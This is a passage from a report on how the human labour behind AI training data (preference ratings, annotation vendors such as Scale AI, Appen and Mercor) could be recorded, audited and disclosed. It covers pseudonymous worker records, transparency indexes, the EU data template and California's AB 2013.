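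Better records would also help workers. AFP (2025) reports that Kenyan data labellers say Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. If both sides had the same record of tasks and payments, an outsider could probably work out who was right.

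### Records and workers' privacy

A complete record could also be used against workers. It would show when and how fast each person works and which answers they prefer, including on political or religious questions.

A vendor can reduce the risk of exposing workers' identities by using pseudonyms. It replaces each name with a code such as W-7Q3 and stores the key linking codes to names separately. The developer receives only the codes, which are enough to show whether a few people made most of a dataset, as happened with Anthropic's early preference data. The vendor should also give each worker a different code for each client, so that two clients can't use the codes to match workers across their files.

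Pseudonyms don't protect everyone. A recording can identify the speaker whatever name is on the file, and colleagues would recognise the only Welsh-speaking surgeon on a project. The vendor could record regions and age bands instead of cities and exact ages, but this would make it harder to study how raters' backgrounds affect a model. Under the GDPR, the records also remain personal data for a vendor that holds the key linking pseudonyms to names.

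An independent auditor could check the full records and publish only the results. The auditor should draw a random sample from the developer's own training files, because a vendor asked for examples might pick its best ones. Suppose the auditor checks 300 labels and finds a valid contract, a payment and the right guidelines for every one. If 1% of all labels lacked at least one of these, a sample with no such labels would occur only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true share of such labels is below 1%.

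The auditor could also use the key to contact some of the workers and ask whether their records are accurate, provided the vendor releases them from their non-disclosure agreements. The vendor Humans in the Loop allowed similar access when Fairwork (2025) assessed it, putting the researchers in touch with its subcontractors and helping them reach workers in different places. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one, so it would be better for a regulator or a group of clients to choose the auditor.

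### Datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets

One good list of questions for such records is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 and modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how the data was collected and cleaned, and what others should use it for. They are also asked to say who collected the data and how much those people were paid.

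CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz et al., 2022) is specifically about annotation by crowdworkers. It asks the makers of a dataset how subjective the task was, whose perspectives they wanted, how they chose the platform and the pay, and what they did when annotators disagreed. It also asks whether annotators can later withdraw their data. An honest answer about disagreement would have preserved some of the information lost from the specimen record when the vendor delivers a single label.

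Both documents describe a whole dataset, so they can't show that a particular label came from a particular contract. They are also voluntary, and the dataset's creators write them. They work best for datasets that researchers publish, because readers can compare the description with the data. A developer that buys private preference data could demand a CrowdWorkSheet from its vendor, which would be an easy improvement even if the public never saw the document.

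### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI developers a point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 41 in a year. The fall probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, since 55 of the 100 items were new and some of the others were stricter. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

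Three of the points concern new data made by people. To earn them, a developer has to name its five largest sources, give the instructions it sent them, and describe the workers' pay, location and protections. The 2025 edition doesn't score data labour separately but includes these three points in a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, where the average score was 31%. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of the 12, and OpenAI earned one. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the areas where most developers disclosed little.

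A high score doesn't necessarily mean that workers were treated well, or that any were involved. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the points for instructions and labour practices because IBM had no new human-made data for its model. A developer can also earn the labour practices point by stating that it doesn't know what the practices are. This rewards honesty, but an auditor learns from such a statement only where to ask next.

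### What Google and Amazon refused to disclose

Silva's statement that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name their annotation services matches what two of the companies told the index.

| Question | Google's answer | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the main sources of new human-made data? | Declined for "safety and security reasons" | Explained what it uses the data for, but named no source |
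| What instructions did they get? | Described general guidelines for buying such work | Not public, though it said that it writes guidelines for annotators |
| What were the workers' pay, location and protections? | Described its general policy | Not public |

Neither Google nor Amazon earned any of the three points. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's argument that detailed information about training data could help attackers manipulate the data. CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives no such reason for Amazon's nondisclosure. CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that Meta disclosed the size of one training set, about 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) for Llama 4 Scout.

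Google's security argument has some merit, since somebody who wanted to corrupt a model could apply for work at the right vendor. But a determined attacker could already learn many vendors' names from SOMO's map or the press. Security is also a weak reason to withhold information about workers' pay, which would be of little use to an attacker. Google could have published pay ranges and countries without naming anyone.

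### Fairwork ratings and company standards

Fairwork's ratings are more useful for judging working conditions, because its researchers talk to workers as well as managers. Fairwork (2025) gave the vendor Sama 3 out of 10 for 2024/2025, even though it recorded 22 actual or promised improvements. Humans in the Loop scored 6. A low score can mean a company didn't provide enough evidence to meet a standard, so it doesn't always prove conditions were bad.

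A rating also covers only the part of the company that researchers examined. Fairwork surveyed the workforce at Appen's centre in Imus, in the Philippines, and interviewed 14 workers in depth. Appen reportedly has more than a million workers, many of them freelancers working from home, whose experience may be quite different. A rating isn't attached to any dataset, so an auditor would still have to find out which site produced the data.

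AI companies have their own sourcing standards. Google told the index that it developed its policy with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and other groups. The policy includes paying all workers above the local living wage and testing each project on a small scale before launch. But Silva reports that none of the four SOMO suppliers that Fairwork had assessed provides a living wage. Google may not use those four, or it may pay more on its own projects, but outsiders can't tell without the vendors' names.

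A reporting template by Partnership on AI (2024) would help with this. In it, companies would state how they make sure that workers receive the promised pay, and whether the rules differ between direct hires and people who work through third parties. Silva writes that Microsoft identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks in a human rights assessment of its AI supply chain. This goes further than a general promise, and the next step would be to name the vendors where it found those risks.

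### The EU's template for training data summaries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The summary covers all stages of training, including the later ones that use human feedback. The template has sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

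The template has no separate section for commissioned human data. A developer might report it as private data from a third party, in which case it must list datasets that are already publicly known but can describe the rest in general terms. It could also report the data under "other sources" with a short description. The template doesn't require the vendor's name, the number of workers, or their countries, pay or instructions. It requires much more detail about web pages, as large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by the amount of content.

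Published summaries can reveal very little. Meta's summary for Muse Image (2026) refers to "vendor networks and Meta personnel", so outside companies were involved, but it doesn't name them. In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta (2026) answers "No" when asked whether it used any source outside the first five categories. If Meta trained that model on human ratings, it must have counted them in one of those five. The summary also describes using AI to generate "ideal responses", a job that developers once gave to data workers. Google's summary for Gemini (2026) explains what its crawlers are for, which may help website owners but doesn't help someone who rated Gemini's answers.

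Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. The public wouldn't learn much about data workers even from strict enforcement, because a developer can complete the template correctly without naming a vendor. The regulator may be able to learn more in private, because the AI Act also requires most developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they obtained it, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see this.

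### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The requirement also covers systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected the data. If a dataset has labels, the summary must describe their types.

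This last requirement clearly covers human feedback. A public Meta notice that answers similar questions lists "human ratings" among the labels its data might have, along with topic, sentiment and safety. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* mentions human evaluation as a possible way of testing quality. A worker couldn't tell from either statement whether a particular project was included.

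A developer could argue that the phrase "sources or owners" lets it name only itself as the owner and leave out its vendors, because contracts usually transfer the finished work to the client. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose pay, countries, instructions or checks for AI use.

| Information about human data | Transparency Index | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's name | Yes | Only indirectly, for publicly known datasets | Perhaps, as a source |
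| Instructions to workers | Yes | No | No |
| Workers' pay and location | Yes | No | No |
| Type of label | No separate question | No separate question | Yes |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty to answer | No | Yes | Yes |

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. California's attorney general could probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

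### What outsiders can find out

Without access to a developer's files, researchers and journalists have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worker testimony | Instructions, real pay and working conditions | Workers sign secrecy agreements and may not know the client |
| Job adverts | Skills, countries and promised pay | Adverts disappear and may not lead to any work |
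| Access requests | A worker's own data and sometimes who received it | Only the worker can ask, and the vendor may not reply |
| Traffic analysis | Which companies a worker's browser contacts | It can't follow data after it reaches the vendor |
| Leaks | Clients, code names and guidelines | They depend on luck and can expose workers |

Worker testimony is probably the best evidence of how instructions and pay worked in practice, but workers take a risk by giving it. One former data worker told AFP that an employer had failed to pay her about $900, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from naming the company. Dias, who did much of her research by joining outside worker groups, reports that Appen's terms prohibit workers from discussing confidential information in such groups.

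Workers can find out more when they pool what they know. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), academics worked with a union of African content moderators to map 17 firms. They needed the workers' help because firms change names and sometimes describe data work only as "call centre services". Even so, they found client information for only seven of the firms. Some of the company information also looks wrong. For example, the paper lists more than three million employees for Africashore, which is more than Walmart has.

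The same project surveyed 81 workers. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Sixty-seven of the 81 were unemployed at the time. Former workers may feel freer to talk, but their knowledge of clients can be out of date. Nearly all the respondents had worked mainly as content moderators, so the survey may not represent people who rate chatbots.

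Job adverts are safer to collect because nobody has to break an agreement. Dias found one from 2024 that offered workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico between $2 and $20 for ten videos of a child doing something such as blowing out candles. The project is no longer available, so researchers need to save adverts when they find them. Appen did not answer her questions about the clients or purposes of the projects she found. An advert like this is good evidence that somebody wanted such videos, but not that anyone delivered them or trained a model on them.

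Access requests and traffic analysis work better for tracing workers' personal data than for tracing the finished work. DiPLab's network captures could show that Outlier's pages contacted advertising companies, but a vendor sends finished ratings to its client from its own servers, so that transfer doesn't appear in the worker's browser traffic. Traffic analysis could reveal more when the task runs on the client's own system, as with Microsoft's UHRS.

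Evidence from two methods is much more convincing than evidence from one, provided the sources are independent. If an advert and a worker's payslip mention the same code name, the project almost certainly existed. But ten workers in one chat group who name the same client may be repeating one person's guess.

### Security failures at Scale AI and Mercor

Leaks have linked clients to projects more directly than any official disclosure. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project documents, covering work for Google, Meta and xAI, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The Google files included manuals for improving Bard, the chatbot that came before Gemini. For xAI, "Project Xylophone" had 700 prompts on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse, meant to make a chatbot better at conversation. Meta's files linked to recordings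 that showed workers what good and bad speech prompts sounded like.

An outsider could see a client, a code name and the instructions together, which none of the public disclosures offers, but the documents didn't show which finished models used the data. Some documents also exposed workers' names and private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems.

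The breach at Mercor in March 2026 came through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including source code and video interviews. The most specific information about a client came from Wired rather than the hackers. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, Wired reported on messages to contractors about a project called Chordus, which taught Meta's models to check their answers against several online sources.

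Mercor's breach also shows that provenance records can create a security risk. A vendor that stores names, identity documents, interviews and work histories together is a very attractive target for hackers. To reduce the risk, it could keep the file linking pseudonyms to names on a separate system and delete face scans soon after checking them. A dated record of the check would usually be enough to show an auditor that the vendor verified a worker's identity.
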